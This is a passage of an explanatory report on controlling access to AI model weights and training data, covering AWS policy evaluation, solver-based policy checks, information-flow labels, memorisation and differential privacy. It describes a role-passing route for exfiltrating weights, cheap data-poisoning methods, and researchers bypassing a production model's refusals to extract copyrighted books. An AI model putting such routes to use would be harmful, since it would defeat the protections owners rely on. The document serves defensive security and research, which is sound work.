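Suppose a second hospital, which competes with the first, lends the company dataset E. A new engineer may read either D or E. Once the engineer has read D, they may not read E, although nobody has changed a rule or a job title. The engineer may still read data from an oil company.

Restricting reading isn't enough. One engineer may read D and the oil company's files, while another reads E and the same files. If the first copies notes on D into the oil company's folder, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to one owner's dataset only if they cannot read any other owner's data, except data disguised so that nobody can identify its owner. Under this rule, a company that serves four competing hospitals needs at least four people to work on their data.

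### The Reeder studies

*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) tested a new grid display for file permissions on 36 people. The grid did far better than the ordinary Windows XP interface. But the team had also switched the conflict rule to "later rule first" (Bauer, 2009, *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*), so the result could have come from the display, the rule or both. They ran a second study to separate the two.

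That study, reported in the 2009 paper, had 54 participants, all students of science, engineering or mathematics who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. After about ten minutes of training, each played a teaching assistant in charge of a music department's file server. The server had roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Six of the 12 tasks tested conflicts between rules.

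The study had three groups of 18 participants. The first used the grid with a method in which the more specific rule wins, and a refusal wins when neither rule is more specific. The second used the grid with the Windows method, and the third used the ordinary Windows interface with the Windows method. Under the Windows method, a rule on a file beats a rule on the folder that contains it, but a refusal wins if two rules concern the same file and different people or groups. Both methods therefore combine specificity and refusal, so the study did not test either principle alone.

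A participant succeeded if the final permissions matched the goal and nothing else had changed unnecessarily:

| Task | Goal | Grid, specificity first | Grid, Windows rule | Windows interface and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Keep his access after joining a barred group | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | Lose his access after joining a barred group | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | Have no access to a folder, though his group may read a file in it | 94% | 39% | 0% |
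| Adria | Read a file in a folder from which she is barred | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | Gain access although one of her groups is barred | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | Same problem as Jana's | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

Jana's task shows why the rule mattered so much. When the more specific rule took precedence, a participant could just add a permission for Jana. Under the Windows rule that permission had no effect, but many participants using the Windows interface assumed they had finished. The published version, *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), reports statistically significant differences in every task except Adria's, five of the six.

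The overall averages depend on the choice of tasks. The researchers chose them so that each rule gave the right answer at once in two tasks and neither did in the other two, but they had no data on how often such situations arise in practice. The averages also count all errors equally. A failure in Kent's task can leave a demoted assistant able to change grades, while a failure in Jana's only leaves someone locked out. For model weights, the first kind of error is far more serious. Still, specificity did best by a wide margin in Lance's task, where the goal was to keep someone out, so choosing it doesn't simply trade security for convenience.

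The percentages don't carry over to security teams. Professionals can test changes and review each other's work, and they often maintain rules that someone else wrote years ago. Reeder and colleagues acknowledge that they could not recreate how hard it is to remember what an old setting was for. Also, "more specific" has a clear meaning for files and folders, because they form a tree, but not for a licence and a data agreement. Two more modest lessons probably carry over: people misjudge the combined effect of rules when they see only the rules, and they are tempted to loosen a rule for everyone when the system makes exceptions difficult.

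### Finding conflicts with a solver

Because no one can check every possible request by hand, AWS's analysis tool Zelkova translates policies into logic, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). It represents a request as a set of variables, chiefly the person, the action and the resource, and a policy as a formula that is true for the requests it permits under deny-overrides. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a permitted request with some unwanted property. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request.

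To test whether anyone outside the hospital's list L can read D, the company would ask the solver for a solution to

permit(p, a, r) ∧ a = read ∧ r = D ∧ p ∉ L

where ∧ means "and" and ∉ means "is not in". If the solver returns the engineer as p, the company has a concrete example of the fault. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe a software company that uses a solver in this way to show that its own staff cannot reach customer data.

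The same method can find contradictory permissions, by searching for a request that one policy permits and another denies. To find people who could both train and approve M, the formula must contain two requests by the same person:

permit(p, train, M) ∧ permit(p, approve, M)

Checking one request at a time would miss this combination. These formulas describe only which requests the policies permit, so they don't cover duties to keep or delete records.

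A solver can also compare two policies. In Backes and colleagues' example, policy X lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova shows that Y permits everything X permits, but X does not permit everything Y does, because Y also opens the class roster to students and the whole folder to the public. Comparing policies is very hard in the worst case, but Zelkova took under 160 milliseconds to answer 99% of questions about real policies.

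Comparing the rules before and after an edit catches mistakes. Cutler and colleagues combine two of the to-do list rules into one. The first lets all users create lists and view their own, and the second stops interns from creating lists. The combined rule looks equivalent, but the solver finds an intern who can no longer view existing lists. Such checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average in three small sample applications. If the company ran one before adding a rule that lets engineers start any service, it would learn that the rule also lets them serve M.

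The formula has to include all the relevant policies. Barnett and colleagues describe a file store whose policy trusts another customer's account, where an administrator passes the access on to one of the account's roles. The store's policy doesn't name the role, so an analysis of that policy alone predicts a refusal, but AWS allows the role's request. They therefore modelled how AWS combines policies of different types. The model matched the real system in all of about 1,500 test cases, and the tests revealed two situations that AWS's documentation had not fully described.

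### Properties that nobody wrote down

AWS told customers that with Zelkova they "no longer need to think about what questions to ask" about their policies. That is reasonable for common questions that AWS has built in, such as whether a file store is open to the public, though someone still had to define "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS's definition depends on how many trusted parties a policy names, and that counting each internet address as a separate party may make a policy look public. No built-in check covers the hospital's condition that staff use D only for research, so the solver can't test it unless someone writes it down.

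*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model for this step. The model splits a document into small requirements, and a person or another model approves each one. From these the system works out which requests the final policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model then writes the policy and Cedar's solver checks it. If one sentence allows what another denies, the system sends the conflict back for review instead of silently applying the denial. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, as in the hospital's agreement, the system asks. In 178 of 200 cases with a reference policy, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

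The reviewer can still approve a misreading. In the paper's example, a musician lets her band members download an album. If the system treats "band member" as a job title, members of any band can download it, and no later check will reveal the mistake because the solver uses the same definition. The company could make a similar error if it translated the hospital's "named staff" as everyone with the title "researcher". The solver would then prove the policy correct, and every researcher in the company could read D.

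## How does a cloud platform work out who can reach a model?

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), some policies grant access and others only limit what those grants can allow. If one granting policy doesn't cover a request, another can still permit it, but a limiting policy usually blocks any request it doesn't cover. AWS publishes the procedure for combining these policies, so an administrator who has all the relevant ones can work out by hand whether an engineer can download M.

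A company keeps its users, files and running services in an AWS account, and a larger company often groups several accounts into an organisation. People and programs usually act through a role, an identity with its own permissions that they take on for a limited period, which AWS calls a session.

### Policies that grant and policies that cap

AWS lists nine types of policy. Six matter here, and the other three mainly concern network routes and sharing between accounts.

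| Policy type | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Grants |
| Resource policy | A resource, such as a storage bucket or an encryption key | Grants |
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | Caps what its identity policies grant |
| Session policy | One session | Caps what that session can do |
| Service control policy (SCP) | One or more accounts | Caps the users and roles in those accounts |
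| Resource control policy (RCP) | One or more accounts | Caps access to the resources in those accounts |

Any of the six can also contain an explicit denial.

SCPs and RCPs differ most in how they affect outsiders. Suppose a careless bucket policy lets someone at another company read M. An SCP can't prevent this because it limits only the users and roles in the company's own accounts, but an RCP can because it limits the bucket itself, whoever makes the request. AWS (2024) introduced RCPs with the example of a rule that blocks everyone outside an organisation from its storage buckets, whatever the individual bucket policies allow. Neither SCPs nor RCPs work in the management account, from which a company runs its organisation, so that account is a poor place to store M.

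### The order of evaluation

For a request within one account, AWS (2025) gives the following order:

1. AWS starts from a refusal. Only the root user, the master login of an account, begins with full access.
2. It searches every applicable policy, of whatever type, for an explicit denial. A single one ends the evaluation with a refusal.
3. It checks the RCPs that cover the resource and refuses the request if they do not allow it.
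4. It does the same with the SCPs that cover the requester.
5. It reads the resource policy. Depending on whom that policy names, an allow here can settle the request at once.
6. It reads the requester's identity policies. If the resource policy has granted nothing, one of these must allow the request.
7. It checks the permissions boundary, if the requester has one.
8. It checks the session policy, if there is one, and allows a request that has passed every step.

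The RCP check in step 3 never fails in practice. AWS attaches an RCP that allows everything, and nobody can detach it, so RCPs can restrict access only through explicit denials. SCPs start with a similar policy, but an administrator can replace it with a list of allowed actions. A permission must then appear at every level of the organisation above the account. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, if a permission is missing at one level, even a user with full administrator rights in the account can't use it.

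### The result as sets

The algebra of Bonatti and colleagues can express most of this in one line. Let I be the requests that the identity policies grant and R those that the resource policy grants. Let B, S, C_SCP and C_RCP be what the boundary, the session policy and the two organisation-wide caps allow, and let D̄ be everything that any policy explicitly denies. If a cap does not exist, its set contains every request. Effective access is then

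((I + R) & B & S & C_SCP & C_RCP) − D̄

A request within one account needs a grant from at least one of the identity policy and the resource policy (the union, +). It must also fall within every cap (the intersection, &).

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* (IAM is the platform's identity and access management service) includes an example in which a user's boundary and identity policy have no permissions in common. The user, Shirley, has a boundary that covers three services, for storage, monitoring and computing. Her only identity policy allows her to create new users, which falls outside those services. She can do nothing, because both the boundary and the policy must allow an action.

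The union is easier to overlook. If the policy on M's bucket lists two permitted readers, anyone else in the same AWS account can still read M if their identity policy allows it, unless the bucket policy denies them access. The hospital's agreement also raised the question of whether its list of named staff was complete.

### Exceptions to the formula

The formula is wrong for some resource policies. When a bucket policy grants access to a role, the boundary and the session policy still limit the grant. When it grants access directly to the role's current session, they do not, unless they contain an explicit denial. If R_role stands for grants to the role and R_session for grants to the session, the correct formula is

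((((I + R_role) & B & S) + R_session) & C_SCP & C_RCP) − D̄

A grant to an individual user can also bypass the boundary. In the AWS boundary guide, a user named Nikhil has a boundary that doesn't mention the service where the company stores its passwords. He can still read one of those passwords if its policy grants him access by name. He can't read the company's log files this way, because his boundary explicitly denies access to them. An administrator who wants a boundary to keep someone away from M should therefore write a denial into it, not just leave M off the list of allowed resources.

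Small differences in wording can have the same effect. A bucket policy can name a role as the party that receives access, or it can grant access to everyone on the condition that the requester is using that role. If the boundary neither allows nor denies that access, it limits only the first kind of grant.

Encryption keys follow a stricter rule. Every key in AWS's key management service, KMS, must have its own policy, and an identity policy can grant use of the key only if the key policy allows it. An identity policy can deny use of the key without the key policy's permission. AWS's *Default key policy* shows that a new key's policy normally includes a statement that lets the account grant access through identity policies. People whom the key policy doesn't name may then be able to use the key, so the key policy alone doesn't show who can decrypt M.

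When one account requests a resource in another, AWS evaluates the request in both accounts and allows it only if both evaluations do, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. The identity policy and the resource policy must therefore both grant access, whereas either can be enough within a single account.

This could give the hospital its own enforcement point. Suppose it keeps D in its own AWS account instead of sending the company a copy. A named researcher then needs an identity policy from the company and a bucket policy from the hospital. If the hospital encrypts D with a KMS key that it manages, the researcher also needs permission from both sides to use the key. AWS would now deny the request unless the hospital had allowed it, and the hospital could withdraw access to any records not yet copied without asking the company.

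### Can the engineer download M?

Suppose M's weights are in an S3 storage bucket in one of the company's AWS accounts. S3 has encrypted them with a key that the company manages in KMS, the AWS key management service. Downloading them requires two permissions, one to read the file and one to decrypt with the KMS key. When a download request arrives, S3 sends KMS the small encrypted key stored beside the file. KMS decrypts that key and returns it, and S3 uses it to decrypt the weights before sending them.

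The engineer works through a role and has no session policy. The other policies are as follows.

| Policy | Relevant content | Read the file | Decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's identity policy | Read any file in the company's buckets; decrypt with any of its keys | Allow | Allow |
| Bucket policy | The serving program's role may read M | Silent | – |
| Key policy | The serving program's role may decrypt; the default statement lets identity policies grant use of the key | – | Left to identity policies |
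| Engineer's boundary | Any action on storage or keys | Allow | Allow |
| SCP | Any action | Allow | Allow |
| RCP | Any action, but nobody from outside the organisation | Allow | Allow |

No denial applies to either action, since the RCP's denial covers only outsiders. The engineer's identity policy allows both the read and the decryption, and every cap permits both. The identity policy can grant decryption because the key policy leaves that decision to identity policies. The engineer can therefore download usable weights, even though neither the bucket policy nor the key policy names the engineer.

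Now the company adds one condition to the key policy. The condition, which an AWS support article describes, restricts the default statement to the account itself, so that identity policies can no longer grant use of the key. The engineer still has permission to read the file, because nothing about the bucket has changed, but no longer has permission to decrypt it, so the download fails. S3 decrypts files before sending them, so the engineer doesn't receive an encrypted copy either.

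Other changes to the original policies give these results:

| Change | Read the file | Decrypt | Download M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key policy no longer lets identity policies grant use of the key | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer's identity policy no longer allows decryption | Yes | No | No |
| Boundary no longer allows storage actions | No | Yes | No |
| Boundary no longer allows storage actions, and the bucket policy names the engineer's session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
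| SCP denies decryption to all roles except the serving program's | Yes | No | No |

Changing either the key policy or the identity policy stops the download, but changing the key policy gives more lasting protection. If an administrator later gives all engineers a broad policy that includes decryption, the engineer regains access to M unless the key policy was changed. The administrator could restore this access without knowing that M exists.

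The key protects M from the company's own staff only because it has a separate policy. Encryption alone would not have helped. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new file by default with keys it manages, and a user with permission to read such a file needs no second permission.

The company could also add a denial to the bucket policy for everyone except the serving program. AWS warns against writing it with the "NotPrincipal" element, which is meant to exempt whoever it names, because the denial still applies to every user or role that has a permissions boundary. If the serving program's role had one, the denial would stop the program from loading M. AWS recommends using a condition on the role's name instead.

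### Refusals and the power to change them

Unlike the intersection rule built in XACML, AWS keeps part of the reason for a refusal. When S3 refuses a request from inside the organisation, the error message usually shows whether the cause was an explicit denial or a missing permission, and which type of policy was responsible. Requesters from other organisations get only "Access Denied". According to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3*, even the detailed message gives only one reason when there are several. An administrator who fixes the policy it identifies may immediately get another refusal, and could end up loosening several policies without asking why each was there.

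The calculation for M also assumes that the engineer cannot change the policies. By default, key administrators cannot decrypt anything, but they can edit the key policy to give themselves permission. The company's list of people who can reach M must therefore include anyone who can edit the key policy or take on the serving program's role.

AWS warns that removing that power from too many people can make a key unmanageable. If the key policy names a single user and someone deletes that user, the company has to ask AWS Support to restore access. The default statement exists partly to prevent this, because it leaves the account's root user in control. The restricted version in the worked case keeps that safeguard.

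The power to create users has a similar effect. In the AWS boundary guide, an administrator called María lets a colleague, Zhang, create new users as long as he gives each one a standard boundary. Zhang has no access to storage, but the users he creates can have it. According to the guide, María is in effect trusting Zhang with storage as well.

### Calling M without reading it

The company can deploy M with SageMaker, the AWS service for training and running models. SageMaker loads the weights into a serving program and provides an endpoint, an address where other programs send requests to M. Calling the endpoint requires a separate permission. The caller doesn't need access to the bucket or the key, because SageMaker fetches the weights using the execution role that the company has assigned to M.

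After the change to the key policy, the engineer can therefore query M but not download it, provided that an identity policy allows calls to the endpoint. Similarly, permission to read and decrypt the weights does not include permission to call the endpoint. People sometimes forget that AWS checks each operation separately. Barking Iguana's technical blog post *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* describes an incident involving a request between accounts, where the overlooked operation was the call to KMS.

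The customer abroad might not appear in any of these policies. If the customer uses the company's website, the website calls the endpoint under its own role, so AWS checks the same role for every customer. The company must therefore check the customer's country in its own software.

The execution role also opens an indirect route to the weights, like the editable serving program in the access matrix. Suppose the engineer can create models in SageMaker and assign them existing roles, which AWS calls passing a role. The engineer writes a program, registers it as the serving program for a new model and passes that model M's execution role. SageMaker then fetches and decrypts M's weights and gives them to the engineer's program. The weakness comes from the permissions to create models and pass roles, neither of which mentions M. Every policy in the worked case still gives the same result, including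 the refusal to let the engineer decrypt.

The company can block most of this route by allowing only an automated release system to pass the role, and only with programs that someone else has reviewed. SageMaker can also cut a serving program off from the network. That makes theft harder, but a malicious program could still return the weights in small pieces, disguised as answers to ordinary questions. The general problem of borrowed authority also affects contractors and AI agents.

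The organisation-wide caps, SCPs and RCPs, don't apply to service-linked roles, which AWS defines so that one of its services can act in other services on a customer's behalf. An execution role is an ordinary role that the company creates, so the caps apply to it.

RCPs don't cover every service either. In July 2026, AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* listed S3 and KMS as supported, but not SageMaker or Bedrock, Amazon's service for models from several developers. The security company Native explains in *AWS RCP Support by Service* that if a resource policy on an unsupported service grants too much access, no organisation-wide limit applies to it. An RCP can therefore keep outsiders away from M's file and its key, but the endpoint needs other protection.

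### Denials on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud grants access through allow policies and blocks it through deny policies. Each resource inherits the allow policies of its project, folders and organisation, in addition to its own. Google Cloud checks deny policies first, and they override allow policies. A deny rule can list exceptions, so a company could bar all contractors from patient data but exempt one researcher.

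On Microsoft's Azure, grants also add up and a denial overrides them, but customers can't write denials directly. Azure creates them itself in certain cases, such as to protect resources that belong to a managed application. A customer can exclude operations from a role, but a second role can still grant them. A company that relied on explicit denials to protect M on AWS would need a different design on Azure, with tighter control over who can assign roles.

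### Gated models and catalogues

A model's developer can also require users to accept its terms. On Hugging Face, a widely used public repository for models, the developer can "gate" a model so that users must log in, agree to its conditions and share their username and email address before downloading it. The developer can have requests approved automatically or review each one. Hosted catalogues such as Bedrock may also require customers to accept the developer's terms before using certain models.

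Access requires both the platform's permission and acceptance of any required terms. In a hosted catalogue, an engineer whose role allows calls to a model still can't use it until the company has accepted the terms. After that, the company's own policies determine which employees may call the model. The acceptance gate records only that someone agreed, and no software behind it can detect whether the company is following the terms.

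A gate on downloads also stops applying once someone copies the weights elsewhere. Suppose the developer of B distributes it through a gated repository. One employee accepts the terms, downloads B and puts it in the company's bucket. From then on AWS applies only the company's policies, and colleagues who have never seen the terms may be able to read the weights. To keep requiring acceptance, the company would have to recreate that rule in its own account, for example by restricting the bucket to a group of employees who have accepted the terms.

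## Who may use training data, and do its restrictions carry over to the model?

A copy of B is still clearly B after it leaves its gated repository. The relationship between M and D is harder to settle, because M is not a copy of D but may contain passages from it. Nobody can tell which passages by looking at the weights. The cloud permissions that keep the engineer from opening D's files don't affect what M learned from them. The company therefore needs both controls on the dataset and a rule about who may use a model trained on it.

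### Securing the dataset

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to track where their data came from and classify it by sensitivity. The classification determines how strictly they encrypt the data and limit access to it. For D, the company's inventory should record the hospital's list of named staff, the permitted purpose, the deletion date and the location of every copy. The company needs those locations to keep a promise to delete the copies.

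Restricting access by purpose is harder because the storage service can't verify that work is really research. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving people sensitive data only when they need it. It also recommends separately restricting who may start or change a training run, since the training program reads the records itself. The company could register each research project that uses D, name a person responsible for it, and have the storage service release the records only to training runs with a registered project number.

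RAND also advises companies to isolate training environments from their other systems and to remove or disguise personal details before training. Isolation stops an engineer from copying D to a laptop during a run. But the finished weights still have to leave the environment, and they may contain patient data.

Encryption protects D in storage and on the network, but an ordinary training program has to decrypt the records to learn from them. RAND suggests using confidential computing for that stage, in which the processor keeps the data in a hardware-isolated area. RAND's baseline controls also include continuous monitoring for unusual access, as well as log backups that nobody can alter. If the hospital later asks who used D, the company can answer from a record that its administrators could not have edited.

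To track provenance, NSA recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Each version of the data has a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and whoever revises the data signs the revision. The training system checks the database's certificate before each run and aborts if the check fails. A permanent ledger can conflict with the duty to delete, and NSA concedes that organisations may need to delete old material. One way to avoid this conflict is to keep the history of changes in the ledger and the patient records elsewhere, where the company can erase them.

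### The right to add data

Permission to write training data needs as much care as permission to read it, because of data poisoning. Outsiders can sometimes change training data without any permission. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what the next user downloads from it. NSA reports that an attacker could often buy enough expired addresses to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, and an attacker who edits pages just before they are copied could get malicious text into as much as 6.5% of the copy.

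If the dataset's curator publishes hashes with the list, users can defeat the first attack by discarding any file that has changed. For Wikipedia, NSA suggests copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. Data crawled from the open web has no curator and no original version to compare with, so neither remedy works. For that data, NSA advises trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

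*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, goes further. It requires all outside data to first enter a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. An automated screen looks for poisoned examples and other hostile content, and only data that passes may move on. Suspicious data goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. Data also goes into quarantine if the screen produces an error or an unclear result, so a failed check does not let data through.

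The draft admits that reliable detection of hostile content is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Staging ensures that no data enters without a check and leaves a record of what came in, but data that passes the check may still be poisoned.

The rule also creates a small access problem. D comes from outside, so it belongs in the staging area. A reviewer who opens a quarantined patient record there is reading D, so the company would have to choose its reviewers from the hospital's list.

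### Labels that travel with information

An access list protects a file but not what a program copies out of it. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed attaching the restriction to the information. In her model every file, variable and user has a security class, which serves as a label, and a relation → states where information may go: A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. An operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two sources. If a program computes a result from objects with classes A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in an object of class C, the program is secure only if

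A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → C

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to a place cleared for both.

The combined class has to be strict enough that each source may flow into it, because otherwise a program could remove the restrictions on medical data by mixing it with other data. It should be no stricter than that, so if medical and financial records may each flow into some class C, a mixture of the two may as well. The combined class is called the least upper bound of the source classes. An ordering in which every pair of classes has both a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound is a lattice.

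Denning also showed that information can flow without anyone copying it. Suppose b is not zero, and a program sets b to zero if a is zero and otherwise leaves b alone. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. Similarly, if the engineer uses D to choose which public articles to train on, the choice can reveal something about the patients even though no record enters the training set.

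For questions about who may read something, the simplest label is a list of people. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, write ℓ(d) for the set of users who may access item d. Something made from two items may go only to people who appear on both lists, so the combined label is the intersection:

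ℓ(M) = ℓ(B) ∩ ℓ(D)

Labels for trust work the other way round. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a label that lists everyone who might have written an item, and combining items takes the union of their lists. M's list of possible writers therefore includes everyone who could have changed D or the data used to train B. The list is very long if B's developer trained it on web pages.

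### M's label

To work out who may use M, let each label contain pairs of a person and a purpose. Suppose the licence for B lets the company's staff and customers use B and models made from it for research or commercial purposes. The hospital's agreement lets the staff on its list, L, use D for research.

| Asset | Who | For what |
|---|---|---|
| B | Staff and customers | Research or commercial use |
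| D | Staff on list L | Research |
| M, trained on both | Staff on list L | Research |

Under this label, the customer abroad can't use M, and the engineer can use it only if the hospital has put them on L. The same restriction applies to M's answers if the company follows NSA's advice that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data.

The amount of data from each source doesn't affect who may use the model. If the company had trained M on ten million public articles and a single restricted record, the intersection would be the same. With several restricted sources, the intersection can be empty. Suppose the company adds dataset E from the competing hospital, and the Chinese Wall rule stops anyone who reads D from reading E. Nobody is then on both lists, so no one may use the model the company paid to train. Wutschitz and colleagues allow for this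 when they write that only users with access to the whole dataset, "if there are any", could safely use the model.

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) describes the same dilemma for a company that wants to train a model on its own code. Training on every repository may let employees learn about code they have no permission to see, but training only on the repositories open to everyone makes the model worse.

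The calculation also assumes that D's label covers anything made from D, which is what the company and the hospital disagree about. Using this assumption as the default when the contract doesn't address the question favours the hospital. Whether that default is reasonable depends largely on how much of D someone could recover from M.

### What models memorise

Researchers usually measure this by giving the model the beginning of a passage known to be in its training data and checking whether it produces the rest. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common version, which uses 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Most studies count only an exact match, so they would miss a patient's history reproduced with one word changed.

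Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. For each passage z the team calculated the probability p that the model would produce the exact 50-token continuation, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens:

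p(z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, the product would be only about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as memorised when p was at least 0.1%, which is one success in a thousand attempts.

On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. Yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and the team got it to write out a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from the opening few words. The results varied just as widely between models. These are the shares of two books that three models, all trained on Books3, could reproduce in pieces:

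| Model | Book | With probability of at least 1% | With probability of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

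To check that the models weren't just guessing well, the team ran the same test on books published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. In one of them, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹³ per cent except the copyright notice and popular quotations. The high figures for older books are therefore very unlikely to be chance.

Safeguards on a commercial service don't reliably prevent users from extracting memorised training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four services in August and September 2025, using only the text the services returned. Without bypassing any safeguards, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its refusals, and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted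 books recovered 10% or less. They chose mainly books that an open model was known to have memorised, so the successes don't give a typical rate. They do show that a customer may not need the weights to extract long passages.

An attacker may also want to know only whether a particular person's data was in the training set, which researchers call membership inference. For D this would be a serious leak, since it would reveal that someone had been a patient. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which involves training many other models for comparison, on models with up to a billion weights. The attack worked better than guessing, but in practical settings it ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for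 guessing. Because this figure is an average, an attacker could still be nearly certain about a few people.

### Is strict inheritance too strict?

The company can fairly use these measurements to argue against M's label. Models do not memorise most of their training data, and Cooper and colleagues found passages from books that they could not extract even with their longest prompts. If M has learned general medical language from D but no patient's details, the label keeps the customer from a useful product without protecting anyone. M's answer about the normal dose of a common drug would also carry D's label, even though it might contain nothing from D.

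But a low average doesn't show that an individual patient's data is safe. A whole novel was memorised even though the average was 0.6%, and a model that retained almost none of D could still reproduce one patient's history. The method also undercounts memorisation, because its threshold is deliberately high and text that one kind of prompt fails to extract may still be in the weights.

The figures could be too high or too low for M, because the three studies concern text from general training and none of them fine-tuned a model on a small confidential dataset. They could be too high because famous books appear many times on the web, which probably helps models memorise them, while a patient's record isn't repeated in that way. They could be too low because doctors often paste old notes into new ones, and a company may run through a small dataset several times during fine-tuning. The company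 would have to measure memorisation in M itself.

The law is unsettled too. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court ruled in a case against OpenAI that memorised works inside a model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. In the two US cases they discuss, the courts found that training can be fair use, within limits, but the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce much of their work.

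Strict inheritance therefore makes sense as a starting point, particularly for medical data, as long as someone can relax it for good reasons. Wutschitz and colleagues call such a step declassification, a deliberate and controlled widening of who may have access. In their example, the system's operator decides when the protection is good enough. In the invented case, the operator would be the company, which wants to sell M, so the hospital should have to agree.

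### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. During training, the program caps the influence of each contribution and adds random noise. Let T be the training procedure, and let D′ be a dataset that differs from D only in one patient's data. T is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

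Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ ignored, adding the patient's data can raise the probability of an outcome from 1 in 1,000 to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. With ε = 10, the formula allows an increase by a factor of about 22,000, so it does not limit that outcome's probability. Wutschitz and colleagues note that ε values up to 10 have nevertheless stopped known attacks in practice, and that experts still disagree about which values are safe.

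The company must also decide what counts as one contribution. If it protects each record at ε = 0.5 and a patient has 20 records, that patient's guarantee weakens to ε = 10. One patient's details may also appear in a relative's notes, and Wutschitz and colleagues warn that such links are hard to find and remove.

The hospital gets protection for each individual patient. Facts about the patients as a group, such as which treatments the hospital prefers and how often they fail, can still pass into M, since no one person's data determines them. A hospital that considers those facts confidential would have no reason to relax the label.

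The noise makes the model less accurate, although starting from a model trained on public data, as the company did with B, considerably reduces the loss of accuracy. Each further training run on the same patients also uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. Once the budget is used up, the company can't update M with those records without weakening the guarantee. If the hospital accepts the value of ε, D's restriction no longer applies to M, but B's still does. M's label becomes ℓ(B), so the customer still needs whatever permission the licence for B requires.

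### Testing the outputs

The company could instead train M normally and then try to extract D from it. Cooper and colleagues' method calculates the probability of a continuation directly from the model, without thousands of repeated prompts, so testers could check every passage in D. The testers would have to be on the hospital's list, because they need the records to write the prompts and a successful test displays a record.

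They would also need a comparison, because if M completes a standard consent form, it may have learned the wording elsewhere. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, Microsoft's Phi-4 reproduced parts of a copyrighted book, although its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Those parts turned out to be famous quotations, including verses from the Bible. M's testers could run the same prompts on B, which was not trained on D, and look at the passages that only M can complete.

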